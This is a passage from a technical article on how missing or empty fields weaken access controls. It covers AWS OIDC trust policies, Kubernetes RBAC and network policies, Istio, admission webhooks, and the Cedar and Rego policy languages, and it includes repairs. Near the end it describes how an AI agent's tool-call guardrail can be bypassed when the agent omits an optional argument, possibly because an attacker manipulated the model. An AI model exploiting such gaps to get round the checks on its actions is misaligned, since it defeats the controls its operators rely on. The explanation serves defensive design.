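A similar omission affected customers who deploy software with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for code stored on GitHub. Since 2021, a job has been able to exchange a signed token for temporary AWS credentials, so developers no longer have to store a permanent AWS key on GitHub. The token's audience field, `aud`, identifies its intended recipient. Its subject field, `sub`, by default identifies the repository and branch the job is running from.

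GitHub jobs that use AWS's standard login step always have AWS's token service as their audience, so a trust policy that tests only the audience admits jobs from every repository on GitHub. The condition makes the policy look restricted, but it doesn't distinguish one customer from another. Amplify's older variant has the same mistake.

Several groups looked for such roles in 2023, and none published an exact count:

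- Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* describes a scan of about 1,500 roles and service accounts on AWS and Google Cloud. "Dozens" had no subject condition. If that means between 24 and 99, the rate was roughly 2% to 7%.
- Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) reports a test of more than 500 roles from over 275 AWS accounts, of which "a number" were vulnerable. In slides from the following year, Tafani-Dereeper (2024), in *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments*, put the number at "dozens".
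- Rijal, Nipper and Emek, in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, describe a study at the dating company Tinder. They expected to find one or two bad roles and found several affected organisations within hours. A missing subject check was the most common fault, and some of the vulnerable roles were AWS's own.

These samples contain only roles whose identifiers appear in public code, so the rate among private projects could be higher or lower. The three searches probably found some of the same roles, so adding their counts would probably count those roles more than once.

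AWS's own setup form was part of the cause. Rezonate found that the form produced a policy with only an audience condition, and that AWS showed a warning about the missing subject condition only if the user opened the policy for editing. Some unofficial tutorials also left out the subject condition.

In other cases the author had written the subject condition and software removed it. Datadog Security Labs found this in an account of the UK's Government Digital Service, which had defined its policy in Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files. In outline, the condition looked like this:

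```
"Condition" : {
  "StringEquals" : { "sub" : "the permitted repository and branch" },
  "StringEquals" : { "aud" : "sts.amazonaws.com" }
}
```

The name `StringEquals` appears twice in one block. Terraform keeps the last entry and silently discards the earlier one, so the policy that reached AWS tested only the audience. Reviewing the source file would not have helped much, because both conditions appear there. The role could read and change backup copies of the government's private code. The agency fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report and found no sign of exploitation in its logs. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* reports that the same duplicate also appeared in one of the top search results for setting up the integration, so many people had probably copied it.

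### Which policies AWS now rejects

AWS now refuses to create a trust policy for GitHub Actions unless its conditions include the subject. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* (2025) states this requirement and adds that the subject's value can't be null or consist only of wildcards. IAM checks both requirements whenever someone creates or updates the policy, and returns an error if either isn't met. The Japanese cloud company Classmethod got that error when it tried to create a role without the subject.

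Sources disagree about when this restriction began. Wiz reports that AWS emailed affected customers on 6 September 2023 that it was blocking new policies of this kind immediately, and that edits to existing ones must comply from 1 November. A later note on Datadog's article dates the restriction to June 2025. The 2023 date is much more likely, because Tafani-Dereeper showed the text of the error in April 2024. The later date may refer to an extension of the rule.

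The rule now also covers other shared services. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* lists 17 identity providers, the outside services that authenticate a caller, and the attribute that a trust policy must test for each. The attribute is the subject for 12 providers, the audience for four (including Cognito), and the session name for Microsoft's Azure Sentinel. A newer version of the list, in AWS's documentation for its Chinese regions, also allows a policy for GitHub Actions to test `job_workflow_ref` instead of the subject. AWS doesn't require a particular attribute if the provider serves only one organisation, because the provider's address already identifies the customer.

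AWS has to maintain this list by hand because nothing in the policy language indicates which attribute separates one customer from another. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reviewed more than twenty vendors and found that the necessary condition varied. Some audience values look like random, customer-specific codes but are identical for every customer. A general rule that every trust policy must have some condition would accept a policy that checks only one of these shared values.

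AWS treats existing policies differently depending on the identity provider. IAM doesn't check an old GitHub policy until someone edits it, so a role left alone since 2022 could still be open. For HashiCorp's hosted Terraform service, STS also refuses to issue credentials if the trust policy doesn't test the subject. Refusing credentials at the point of use protects roles with old policies, as it did for Cognito, but it can also break a customer's deployments when the customer hasn't changed anything.

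The checks also don't test whether a condition is narrow enough. Rezonate tested 20 organisations for patterns with a wildcard in the organisation's name, which can match the names of unrelated organisations, and found one that was vulnerable. Such a pattern isn't *only* a wildcard, so it would pass the GitHub check as AWS describes it. AWS's current setup form prevents this mistake by requiring the organisation's name and refusing wildcards in it. But the repository and branch fields are optional, and if the user leaves them blank, AWS fills in a wildcard for each, which opens the role to every repository in the organisation.

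## Kubernetes: one syntax, opposite meanings of empty

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software on a group of machines, called a cluster. Administrators describe the setup they want in YAML, a text format for settings, and Kubernetes starts the programs, connects them and restarts them when they fail. Its policy formats mix fields that grant access with fields that narrow it, often in the same rule, so an empty list can mean "nothing" on one line and "everything" two lines later.

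### Roles: no names means every name

People and programs inspect or change a cluster by sending requests to its API server. Role-based access control (RBAC) determines which requests succeed. As Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains, an administrator writes a role, which is a list of rules, and a binding, which gives the role to particular users, groups or programs. Rules can only add permissions, and RBAC doesn't allow a request that no rule covers.

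Suppose a mail program needs one password. Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called secrets, so the rule might look like this:

```
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["secrets"]
  resourceNames: ["mail-password"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The `resources` field specifies the kind of object, and `verbs` lists the permitted actions. Both fields grant access. A rule without verbs would permit nothing, and Kubernetes' *PolicyRule* reference page marks `verbs` as required. The optional `resourceNames` field narrows that access, but if it is left empty, "an empty set means that everything is allowed."

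If somebody deletes the `resourceNames` line, the mail program can read every secret in its namespace (a named division of the cluster), including secrets created later. If the binding covers the whole cluster, the program can read every secret in the cluster. Changing the line to `resourceNames: []` has the same effect, so a serialiser that then drops the empty list does not change what the program can read. The mail program works as before, and nothing draws attention to the change.

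People may also delete the `resourceNames` line to get failing requests to work. RBAC cannot restrict `create` requests by object name, because a new object's name may not be available when the API server checks the request. It can restrict `list` requests, but only if the client filters them by the permitted name. Someone who adds `list` or `create` to the rule above will therefore find that ordinary requests fail until they remove `resourceNames`. For `create`, a separate rule containing only that verb would be safer.

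Other empty values in RBAC have other meanings. In `apiGroups`, the empty string names the core group of objects, which includes pods and secrets. In an aggregated role, which combines several others, an administrator writes `rules: []` and Kubernetes fills in the list from every role with a matching label. Kubernetes also treats permissions missing from its built-in roles as accidental omissions and restores them each time the API server starts, unless an administrator has switched this off for the role.

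### Network policies: three levels of empty

A pod is one or more programs that Kubernetes runs together as a unit. By default, every pod in a cluster can connect to every other. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes how to restrict this with a policy that selects some pods and lists the incoming ("ingress") or outgoing ("egress") connections they may have:

```
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {role: db}
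  policyTypes: ["Ingress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: frontend}
    ports:
    - port: 6379
```

Pods with the label `role: db` now accept connections only from `frontend` pods, and only on port 6379. The next table shows what happens when parts of such a policy are missing or empty. Where the table lists "None", a pod still accepts connections from the machine it runs on.

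| What the author writes | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| No policy for the pod | All incoming and outgoing connections allowed |
| A policy with no `ingress` field | No incoming connections allowed |
| `ingress: []` | None allowed |
| `ingress: [{}]` | All allowed |
| A rule with no `from` | Any source allowed, on the ports in the rule |
| `podSelector: {}` at the top | The policy covers every pod in the namespace |
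| `podSelector: {}` as an entry in `from` | Every pod in the policy's namespace allowed |
| No `policyTypes` field | The policy covers incoming traffic, and outgoing traffic only if it has an egress rule |

For the rows about incoming traffic, assume that the policy selects the pod and covers ingress, and that no other policy applies. Let A be the set of policies that cover a pod for incoming traffic. The pod accepts a connection c if

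A = ∅, or some policy in A has an ingress rule r such that from(r) and ports(r) both match c.

With no policy, A is empty and all traffic passes. A single policy puts a pod under default deny, even if the policy contains no rules. The documentation for OKD, a community version of Kubernetes, says that a policy with an empty `ingress` field serves only to isolate the pod in this way. `ingress: []` contains no rules, so it allows nothing. `ingress: [{}]` contains one rule, which has no `from` or `ports` field to limit it, so it matches every connection.

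An empty `from` field matches every source. Its entries are alternatives, like the rules in `ingress`, so by the same logic an empty `from` ought to match none. Debian's *V1NetworkPolicyIngressRule*, a copy of the field reference, documents this behavior for a `from` that is "empty or missing". Deleting the last permitted source therefore opens the port to everyone, whereas deleting the whole rule would have closed it.

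The meaning of an empty selector is easier to justify. A pod must meet every condition in a selector, so a selector with no conditions matches every pod. The same logic applies to AWS's `ForAllValues`. An empty selector at the top of a policy therefore extends the restriction to more pods, while one inside `from` allows traffic from more sources.

Leaving out `policyTypes` can block traffic the author meant to allow, or allow traffic the author meant to block. An author who writes only egress rules also blocks all incoming traffic, because Kubernetes always adds ingress to the policy types and the policy has no ingress rules. An author who writes only `egress: []` to block outgoing traffic doesn't restrict it at all, because Kubernetes adds egress only if the policy contains an egress rule, and an empty list contains none. `ingress: []` does block incoming traffic. Naming only the intended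 direction in `policyTypes`, here `["Egress"]`, avoids both problems.

Kubernetes adds up the permissions from all the network policies that cover a pod, and these policies have no deny rules. One policy with `ingress: [{}]` therefore allows all incoming traffic to the pods it covers, even if other policies restrict it. The sender's egress policies can still block a connection between two pods, because they must allow it too.

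Even a correct network policy has no effect unless the cluster has a separate network plugin that enforces it, and the API server accepts the policy either way. When applying policies, most plugins also ignore pods that use their machine's own network address.

### Checks that misjudge empty policies

The documentation for Kubernetes 1.35 shows the `[{}]` form in an example but never compares it with `[]`. An open proposal, Kubernetes' *Update the Network Policies Page*, would add that `[{}]` matches everything, `[]` matches nothing, and a missing rule list is treated as `[]`. Its sample file has `ingress: []` followed by a comment that removing the line also works.

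Automated checks can get this wrong too. *Restrict NetworkPolicy with Empty podSelector*, a ready-made check from the policy engine Kyverno, flags every network policy whose top-level selector is empty, except those named `default-deny`. It would flag Kubernetes' own example of a default-deny policy, which is named `default-deny-ingress`. A policy that admitted everyone would pass if it were named `default-deny`.

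*Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024) describes a preliminary test of seven checking tools on 60 popular Helm charts, which are reusable packages of Kubernetes files. One tool, Checkov, tested only whether a network policy existed, so an empty policy passed. The paper adds that an empty policy has no effect in practice, which is true if the policy is in the wrong namespace. In the right one, a policy with an empty selector and no rules would block all incoming traffic.

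Products don't always follow the documented meaning, either. Red Hat's bug report *NetworkPolicy* describes an OpenShift customer whose policy had a `from` entry that admitted a whole namespace. The platform's web form added `podSelector: {}` to that entry. This should have changed nothing, since an empty selector matches every pod in the namespace, but connections timed out until the customer removed the selector. The report doesn't identify the cause.

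### Istio: an empty specification and an empty rule

Istio is an add-on that places a proxy in front of each program in a cluster and checks requests there. Without an authorization policy, it allows every request. Once a program has at least one policy with the action ALLOW, Istio refuses any request that no ALLOW policy matches. Two very similar specifications then have opposite effects:

```
spec: {}              # allows nothing

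spec:
  rules:
  - {}                # allows everything
```

In the first, the list of rules is missing, so the policy never matches. In the second, the list has one rule with no conditions, so it always matches. Neither specifies an action, and Istio uses ALLOW for both. With DENY, the results are reversed:

| Action | `rules` left out | `rules: [{}]` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALLOW | Allows nothing | Allows everything |
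| DENY | Denies nothing | Denies everything |

Istio's convention is at least consistent, because a missing rule list never matches a request and an empty rule always does. But to predict the outcome, policy writers also have to consider the policy's action and any other policies that apply. For example, deleting a program's last ALLOW policy lets in every request that no other policy blocks, even if the deleted policy allowed nothing.

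Istio has renamed its example policy with `spec: {}`. The example is named `deny-all` in an archived version of Istio's *Authorization Policy* reference page and `allow-nothing` in a later version of the reference. The new name is more accurate because a second ALLOW policy can still let requests through. Istio's guide now uses `deny-all` for a DENY policy with one empty rule, which no ALLOW policy can override.

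Wildcards and missing fields also differ in Istio. Setting `principals: ["*"]` requires the caller to have a verified identity, which Istio calls a principal, while leaving the field out also admits callers without one. A reader who assumes that both mean "anyone" might delete the line as redundant, which would open the program to unauthenticated callers.

### When the check itself is missing: `failurePolicy`

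An admission webhook is an outside program that the API server calls before it stores a new or changed object. An organisation might use one to reject pods that run with too many privileges. If the webhook is down or too slow, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the API server lets the request through without the check (`Ignore`) or rejects it (`Fail`).

The default for an omitted `failurePolicy` changed from `Ignore` in v1beta1, the trial version of the format, to `Fail` in v1, the stable version, according to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*. Kubernetes introduced v1 in release 1.16 and stopped serving v1beta1 in release 1.22. An author who updates the version number in an old file and adds the fields that v1 newly requires can therefore turn a fail-open check into a fail-closed one without touching `failurePolicy`.

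The reason for the change is less clear. Kubernetes' *KEP-492* (2019), the proposal for the stable version, discusses several other new defaults, including a cut in the time limit from 30 seconds to 10. But its draft of v1 still has `Ignore` as the default for `failurePolicy`, so the decision must have come later or elsewhere. Security is the most likely motive, because people often use webhooks to enforce security rules. A new version of a format is also a good time to change a default, because existing files keep their meaning.

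Some products that rely on webhooks still use the old behaviour. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that version 3.17 of Gatekeeper, a policy engine for Kubernetes, sets `Ignore` and relies on later audits to find bad objects that got in during an outage. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* documents the same setting in version 2.14 of KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program are running. The safer default applies only when the field is left out, and these products fill it in for their users.

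They have a reason to, as an outage recounted in iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* and originally described by the company Jetstack shows. A webhook with `Fail` stopped responding, and the API server then refused every change that the webhook was supposed to check, including the changes needed to restart the webhook's own pods. Administrators can still remove the broken check in this situation because, as KEP-492 notes, the API server never calls webhooks about changes to webhook settings.

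For a webhook, an empty selector is the strict choice because the webhook then checks every object. KEP-492 warns against using the optional object selector for mandatory checks, since users could avoid the check by changing an object's labels.

The migration guide lists other changes to what missing and empty values mean:

- A PodDisruptionBudget limits how many pods maintenance work may take down at once. In v1beta1, an empty selector covered no pods, while in v1 it covers all pods in the namespace. A missing selector covers none in either version.
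- A setting that divides the API server's capacity among types of request has a default of 30. In v1, Kubernetes no longer replaces an explicit 0 with 30.
- For some fields, Kubernetes removed the default and made authors supply a value. One is `sideEffects`, which states whether calling a webhook changes anything outside the request.

Making a field required is the only one of these changes that leaves the author nothing to guess. It also visibly breaks old files that omit the field, because the API server rejects them.

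### How often people leave restrictions out

The best count of missing network policies comes from Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Job*. They installed 287 open-source Helm charts from six organisations, each in an empty cluster, and compared the charts' files with the network ports the programs opened. They found 634 misconfigurations, with at least one in 90% of the charts.

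The most common problem was an omission, with network policies missing or present but switched off in 241 charts (84%). Only 11 charts explicitly set `hostNetwork: true`, which puts a pod on its machine's own network, where network policies usually don't apply to it.

The rate depended heavily on who the chart was for. Among charts that organisations published for others or built for production use, 239 of 244 had no active network policy. Among those that Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency maintained for their own software, 2 of 46 lacked one. Some maintainers told the researchers that network policies were too specific to each user to belong in a shared chart. That is reasonable, but anyone who installs such a chart without adding a policy gets Kubernetes' default, which allows every connection.

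Bufalino and colleagues demonstrated the harm with Concourse, a tool that builds and tests software. Concourse opens control channels to its worker machines on changing port numbers. With no network policy in place, any pod in the cluster could send commands through these channels. The researchers used them to start programs of their choice and edit running jobs. An attacker would first need to control a pod.

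The researchers switched on the policies in all 101 charts that had them. In 18 of those charts, other pods could still reach ports the researchers had identified as misconfigured.

The 84% suggests that most authors of shared charts left the restriction out or off by default. It does not estimate how many working clusters lack network policies, because some users add their own after installing a chart, and the sample excluded charts that needed much manual setup.

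Container privileges show a similar pattern. Linux divides the powers of its administrator account into "capabilities", and a container (a packaged program inside a pod) gets a standard set of them unless the file specifies otherwise. *KubeCap* (2026) covers 150 open-source projects with containers, drawn from three collections. About three-quarters of them didn't set capabilities. Of the 38 that did, 29 were strict, removing every capability and adding back particular ones if necessary. Those 29 may not have been strict for every container, since the study counted whole projects.

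*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) sorted 2,613 posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow into five categories. The largest was "access and privileges", with 23.8% of the posts. These shares measure what developers ask about, not how common each mistake is. People rarely post a question about a missing restriction that has caused no trouble, so the method probably undercounts omissions.

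The same researchers tested whether language models could repair faulty files. The best model succeeded 89.06% of the time, and adding Kubecurity, a tool that fills in missing required fields with default values, raised this to 98.5%. A repair counted as successful if the file was valid and three checking tools found no faults. The test didn't check whether the repaired file did what its author wanted.

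### An explicit grant to every Google account

The best-known finding about Kubernetes permissions involves no missing field. Kubernetes puts everyone who logs in to a cluster's API server into the group `system:authenticated`. By default, this group can read only basic information. Administrators can grant it more permissions by naming it in a binding, which looks like a convenient way to give all colleagues the same access.

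On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version, the group includes anyone with a Google account. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, scanned about 250,000 GKE clusters in a known range of internet addresses over one week. It looked for clusters that had given the group additional roles:

- About 1,300 clusters (0.5%) had done so, and Orca classed them as potentially vulnerable.
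- In 108 of those, the roles allowed an immediate takeover or similarly serious access, such as reading every secret in the cluster.

The Record reported that just over 1,300 clusters were susceptible. The Hacker News (2024) mistakenly reported as many as 250,000, which was the number Orca scanned.

*How the Sys:All Loophole Allowed Us to Penetrate GKE Clusters in Production* (Yakobi, 2024) describes a NASDAQ-listed company that had given the group full control of its clusters. Orca's researchers found AWS credentials in one cluster's settings, used them to open the company's storage, and found administrator passwords for other systems in the logs there.

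Orca attributes these bindings to administrators who thought the group contained only their own users. That is plausible, because the equivalent group on Amazon's and Microsoft's hosted versions contains only accounts the customer has defined. But the scan recorded permissions, not why administrators granted them, and some may have copied the binding from an example or added it for a quick test.

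A stricter default for omitted fields would not have prevented this, because someone had written each grant. Google instead stopped administrators from binding the group to `cluster-admin`, the built-in role with full control, starting in GKE version 1.28. They can still bind it to other roles, including a custom role that can read every secret.

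## Cedar and Rego: what happens when an attribute is missing

Unlike the policy formats of IAM and Kubernetes, which were each built for one platform, Cedar and Rego are general-purpose policy languages whose engines can serve as the policy decision point for any application. AWS released Cedar as open source, and Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the engines that companies use to check agents' actions outside the model. In either language, a policy that denies by default can still allow a call that one of its rules was meant to block, because the call omits the argument that the rule tests.

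### How Cedar decides

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. Its scope specifies who may or may not do what to which resource, and its optional `when` and `unless` conditions test attributes. A record called `context` holds facts about the request itself, such as the time or the caller's network address. When an agent calls a tool, the tool's arguments usually go there too.

For a request q, let P(q) be the set of permit policies that evaluate to true, and F(q) the set of forbid policies that do. The rule given by Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, is:

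Allow if P(q) ≠ ∅ and F(q) = ∅; otherwise Deny.

If there are no policies, Cedar denies the request, which its policy guide calls an implicit deny. One forbid policy overrides any number of permit policies, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* points out that IAM has the same properties.

When an attribute is missing, most IAM operators return true or false, but in Cedar, reading the attribute is an error. Cutler and colleagues explain that it is unclear what value Cedar should return. They considered null but rejected it as a repeat of the "billion dollar mistake", a well-known description of null references in programming languages.

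*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error, so the policy counts as neither a matching permit nor a matching forbid. Ignoring a forbid policy can therefore give someone access, though ignoring a permit policy can't.

### A forbid policy that disappears

Suppose a company gives an agent a tool called `share_file`. Its optional `audience` argument can be "staff" or "public", and if the agent leaves it out, the tool creates a public link. The company wants the agent to share files only with staff:

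```
permit (principal, action == Action::"share_file", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"share_file", resource)
when { context.input.audience != "staff" };
```

If the agent asks for a public link, the forbid policy evaluates to true and Cedar denies the call. If the agent leaves out `audience`, this happens instead:

1. The permit policy has no conditions, so it evaluates to true.
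2. The forbid policy tries to read `context.input.audience`, which doesn't exist, and raises an error.
3. Cedar ignores the forbid policy, so P(q) has one member and F(q) has none.
4. Cedar allows the call, and the tool creates a public link.

No attack is necessary. The agent only has to omit an argument that the tool's description calls optional.

Cedar's developers intended this behaviour. A test in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0 adds four policies one at a time and, after each, sends the same request with an empty context:

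| Policy added | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Permit everything | Allow |
| Permit if `context.bad` is 2 | Allow |
| Forbid if `context.bad` is 2 | Allow |
| Forbid everything | Deny |

Disselkoen and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Cedar denies a request whenever a forbid policy is satisfied, and allows one only if a permit policy is satisfied. The `share_file` example is consistent with both theorems, because its forbid policy raised an error and so was not satisfied. A forbid policy that can raise an error can't enforce a universal rule, although Cutler and colleagues describe forbid policies as guardrails that can do so.

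In an example from One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a policy forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork == true`. When a call comes from another network, the application omits the attribute instead of setting it to false. The policy appears to block such a call, since the exception doesn't apply. But Cedar raises an error when it tries to evaluate the exception, so the forbid policy has no effect and a broader permit policy lets the caller connect.

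A missing group membership can have the same result without causing an error. Cedar's `in` operator tests whether a user belongs to a group, and returns false if the application's data don't include the membership. One sample policy in the Cedar paper forbids interns from creating task lists, while another permits everyone to create them. If Aaron is an intern but the application's data omit this, he can create a list.

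### Repairing the policy: `has`, schemas and the validator

The `has` operator tests whether an attribute exists. Cedar doesn't evaluate the right side of `&&` if the left side is false, so an author can avoid the error like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"share_file", resource)
when { context.input has audience &&
       context.input.audience != "staff" };
```

But this version still allows the call when `audience` is missing, because the condition is then false and the forbid policy doesn't apply. A design proposal for Cedar describes a similar policy for protecting private documents as a "no-op" for resources that lack the attributes it tests. That may be right for resources that privacy doesn't apply to, but it is wrong for a tool that makes links public by default.

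The author should instead describe the acceptable case and forbid everything else:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"share_file", resource)
unless { context.input has audience &&
         context.input.audience == "staff" };
```

Now a missing `audience` makes the exception false, so the forbid policy applies and Cedar denies the call. One Cloud Please repairs the administrative endpoint in the same way. (Its repaired sample also drops the limits on action and endpoint, so anyone who copied it would forbid every action from outside the administrative network.)

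A simpler repair is to delete the forbid policy and add `when { context.input.audience == "staff" }` to the permit policy. This is safe even without `has`, because if the argument is missing, Cedar ignores the permit policy and denies the call by default, unless another permit policy allows it.

A developer can catch unguarded conditions early by writing a schema, which lists the application's types of users and resources, its actions, and the attributes of each, including which are optional. Cedar's validator checks the policies against the schema and reports an error if a policy reads an optional attribute without first testing for it with `has`. If the schema marks `audience` as optional, the validator rejects the original forbid policy.

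Both guarded versions should pass validation, including the one that allows the call, because the validator checks whether a policy can raise an error, not whether it blocks the calls its author wanted to block. Cedar's analysis tools can help by translating policies into logical formulas and searching for a request that one set of policies allows and another denies. For the two guarded versions, the search would find the call without an `audience`.

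Cedar's validation guide describes several other limits:

- Validation is separate from authorization, so it protects an application only if someone runs it before using the policies.
- The proof that valid policies don't raise most errors assumes that requests match the schema. By default, the application is responsible for this. If the schema marks `audience` as required but a call arrives without it, an unguarded policy can pass validation and still raise an error.
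- A change to the schema can make previously valid policies raise errors.
- The validator doesn't rule out errors from missing users or resources, or from sums too large for a 64-bit number.

Integer overflow could let a caller switch off a limit. For example, a policy might forbid payments when `context.input.amount + context.input.fee > 1000`. Adding a fee of 1 to an amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 would overflow, so Cedar would raise an error and ignore the policy. A payment tool would probably reject that amount, but the policy was supposed to stop it first.

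An application can also check for errors at run time, since Cedar returns its decision with a list of the policies that raised errors. One Cloud Please suggests that developers could treat an Allow with errors as a denial. This would have blocked the public link, but it would also refuse some legitimate requests when an unrelated permit policy contains a mistake.

### Why ignore errors?

Cedar's security guide states the rule without giving a reason for it, and a comment in the source code says only that the developers debated other ways to handle errors. The rule is probably meant to keep policies independent, since the guide also says that evaluating one policy can't affect another. In AWS's example of a photo-sharing application, each user's sharing choices become policies, so there may be thousands of them. If any error led to a denial, a mistake in one permit policy could block requests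 that other policies allow.

This is a good reason to ignore permit policies that raise errors, but a much weaker reason to ignore forbid policies that do. Cedar could treat a forbid policy as satisfied when it raises an error, and still ignore permit policies that raise errors. A typo in a forbid policy that covers every user and action could then block the whole application, but people would notice that quickly, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults. An ignored forbid policy may go unnoticed unless somebody reads the list of errors.

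Some other engines can be stricter. Version 0.55.0 of the policy engine Cerbos adds a mode that turns errors in conditions into explicit denials "instead of silent skips". Joshi and colleagues' prototype defaults to denial after any exception, timeout or missing rule.

### Rego: undefined values

Rego has no built-in concept of allowing or denying. A policy's rules assign values to names, and the application queries one of them, often `allow`. Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar as an alternative, object that each policy author has to choose how to represent a decision, which can make policies hard for others to understand.

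In Rego, reading a missing attribute gives undefined instead of an error. An undefined expression makes a rule fail, just as a false one does. A name is also undefined if no rule gives it a value. The keyword `not` succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined.

Here is the `share_file` policy with the same fault as the original Cedar version:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
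    input.tool == "share_file"
    not deny
}

deny if input.args.audience != "staff"
```

If the agent leaves out `audience`, the comparison is undefined, so `deny` is undefined too. `not deny` then succeeds, and `allow` is true.

The `default` keyword doesn't prevent this, because it supplies a value only if no rule does, and here the `allow` rule succeeds. Adding `default deny := false` wouldn't change the result either, because `not deny` also succeeds when `deny` is false.

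Changing the last line repairs the policy:

```
deny if not input.args.audience == "staff"
```

For any audience in the request, `audience != "staff"` and `not audience == "staff"` give the same answer. If the audience is missing, the `!=` test fails and the `not` test succeeds, so only the repaired rule denies the call. The table compares the policies for `share_file`, each combined with a rule that otherwise permits the call:

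| Rule | Audience is "public" | Audience is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar: forbid when audience `!= "staff"` | Deny | Allow |
| Cedar: forbid when `has` audience and audience `!= "staff"` | Deny | Allow |
| Cedar: forbid unless `has` audience and audience `== "staff"` | Deny | Deny |
| Rego: deny if audience `!= "staff"` | Deny | Allow |
| Rego: deny if not audience `== "staff"` | Deny | Deny |

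Using `not` can also make a policy allow a request when an attribute is missing. A rule such as `allow if not input.user.suspended` admits a suspended user if the application fails to load the `suspended` field.

If a policy leaves out `default allow := false` and no `allow` rule succeeds, OPA's server returns a response without a result, and the application has to interpret it. Code that refuses a call only when the result is `false` would let the call through.

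The default value also affects what happens when an attribute is missing. Product documentation hosted on cljdoc includes a Rego policy that returns numbers, where a negative number refuses a request and zero or more grants it. The default is −1, and one rule grants access if the caller's ID is not an empty string. If the ID is missing, that rule fails and the request stays refused. The documentation advises against combining a default of 0 with deny rules. With that design, a rule that refused empty IDs would not fire for a missing one, so the request would be granted.

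Such mistakes are probably harder to notice in Rego than in Cedar. Cedar lists the policies that raised errors, whereas an undefined value is a normal part of evaluating a Rego policy. By default, OPA also treats many errors as undefined, such as failing to convert "abc" to a number.

### Removing information should never gain access

All of these failures violate one formal property. Write q ⊑ q′ if request q contains only facts that are also in q′, and rank Deny below Allow. A policy p has the property if:

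q ⊑ q′ implies p(q) ≤ p(q′).

In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (2006), Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call a policy language safe if every policy written in it that allows a request with some facts missing also allows the complete request. Requests must never contain false information, but they need to be complete only if the language is unsafe.

The original `share_file` policy fails because it allows a call without an `audience` but denies the same call with `audience` set to "public".

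If a policy refuses contractors but would admit the same people if they were employees, a safe version must also refuse anyone whose status is unknown. The application then has to supply that status for every caller, or employees whose status is missing will be locked out.

Neither Cedar nor Rego is safe in this sense. Cedar could fix much of the problem by treating forbid policies that raise errors as satisfied, while still ignoring permit policies that raise errors. When a condition reads an attribute directly, removing the attribute either leaves the result unchanged or causes an error. With this change, the error could only stop a permit policy from applying or make a forbid policy apply, so omitting the attribute would never gain access.

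Cedar would still not be completely safe, because an author could write a permit policy that applies when an attribute is absent, such as `when { !(context has blocked) }`. Missing group membership would also remain a problem, because `in` returns false instead of raising an error.

In Rego, a missing attribute leads to an allow mainly through negation. A policy that reaches `allow` only through simple positive tests is safe, since removing facts can only make those tests fail. But removing a fact can make a rule that uses `not` succeed. The repaired `share_file` policy uses `not` twice, in `deny` and again in `allow`, and the two cancel out. Tests over whole lists can also lead to an allow without any `not`, because Rego's `every` is true for an empty list, as is AWS's `ForAllValues`.

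Policy writers can therefore prevent a missing attribute from granting access in either language by writing only permissions and testing only for facts that are present. But separate prohibitions are useful when many people write permissions. In AWS's photo-sharing example, one forbid policy stops users from seeing other people's private photos, even if the owner has shared them by accident. Without it, the application would have to add a privacy test to every sharing policy.

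XACML can track what a missing attribute might have changed. It relies on the same `MustBePresent` flag as ACAL. When the flag is true, a missing attribute produces Indeterminate instead of an empty collection. The flag was optional in XACML 2.0 and defaulted to false, but version 3.0 requires the policy author to set it.

XACML 3.0 also records which decision the rule could have produced. If the deny rule for `share_file` has the flag set to true and `audience` is missing, its result is "Indeterminate, possibly Deny". Under the deny-overrides combining method, that result and a Permit from the broader rule give "Indeterminate, possibly Deny or Permit". An enforcement point that goes ahead only on a clear Permit then refuses the call. If the author chooses permit-overrides instead, the broader rule's Permit takes precedence and the call goes through, even with the flag set.

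Crampton and Morisset's *PTaCL* (2012) deals with callers who deliberately hide attributes. If it is unclear whether a policy applies to a request, PTaCL returns the results for both possibilities. For `share_file`, the deny rule might or might not apply, so the combined result is the set {Deny, Allow}. An enforcement point can refuse every request whose set contains anything other than Allow. This method can't detect a caller who has two roles and reveals only one, because the role attribute is present.

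Deliberately hidden attributes are a realistic concern for agents. The application normally supplies the user's identity, but the model writes the tool's arguments, so an attacker who can influence the model may be able to make it leave one out.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents. Its Cedar-based policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write policies in Cedar, or in ordinary language that AWS converts to Cedar. They store the policies in a policy engine and attach the engine to a gateway, which checks the agent's tool calls.

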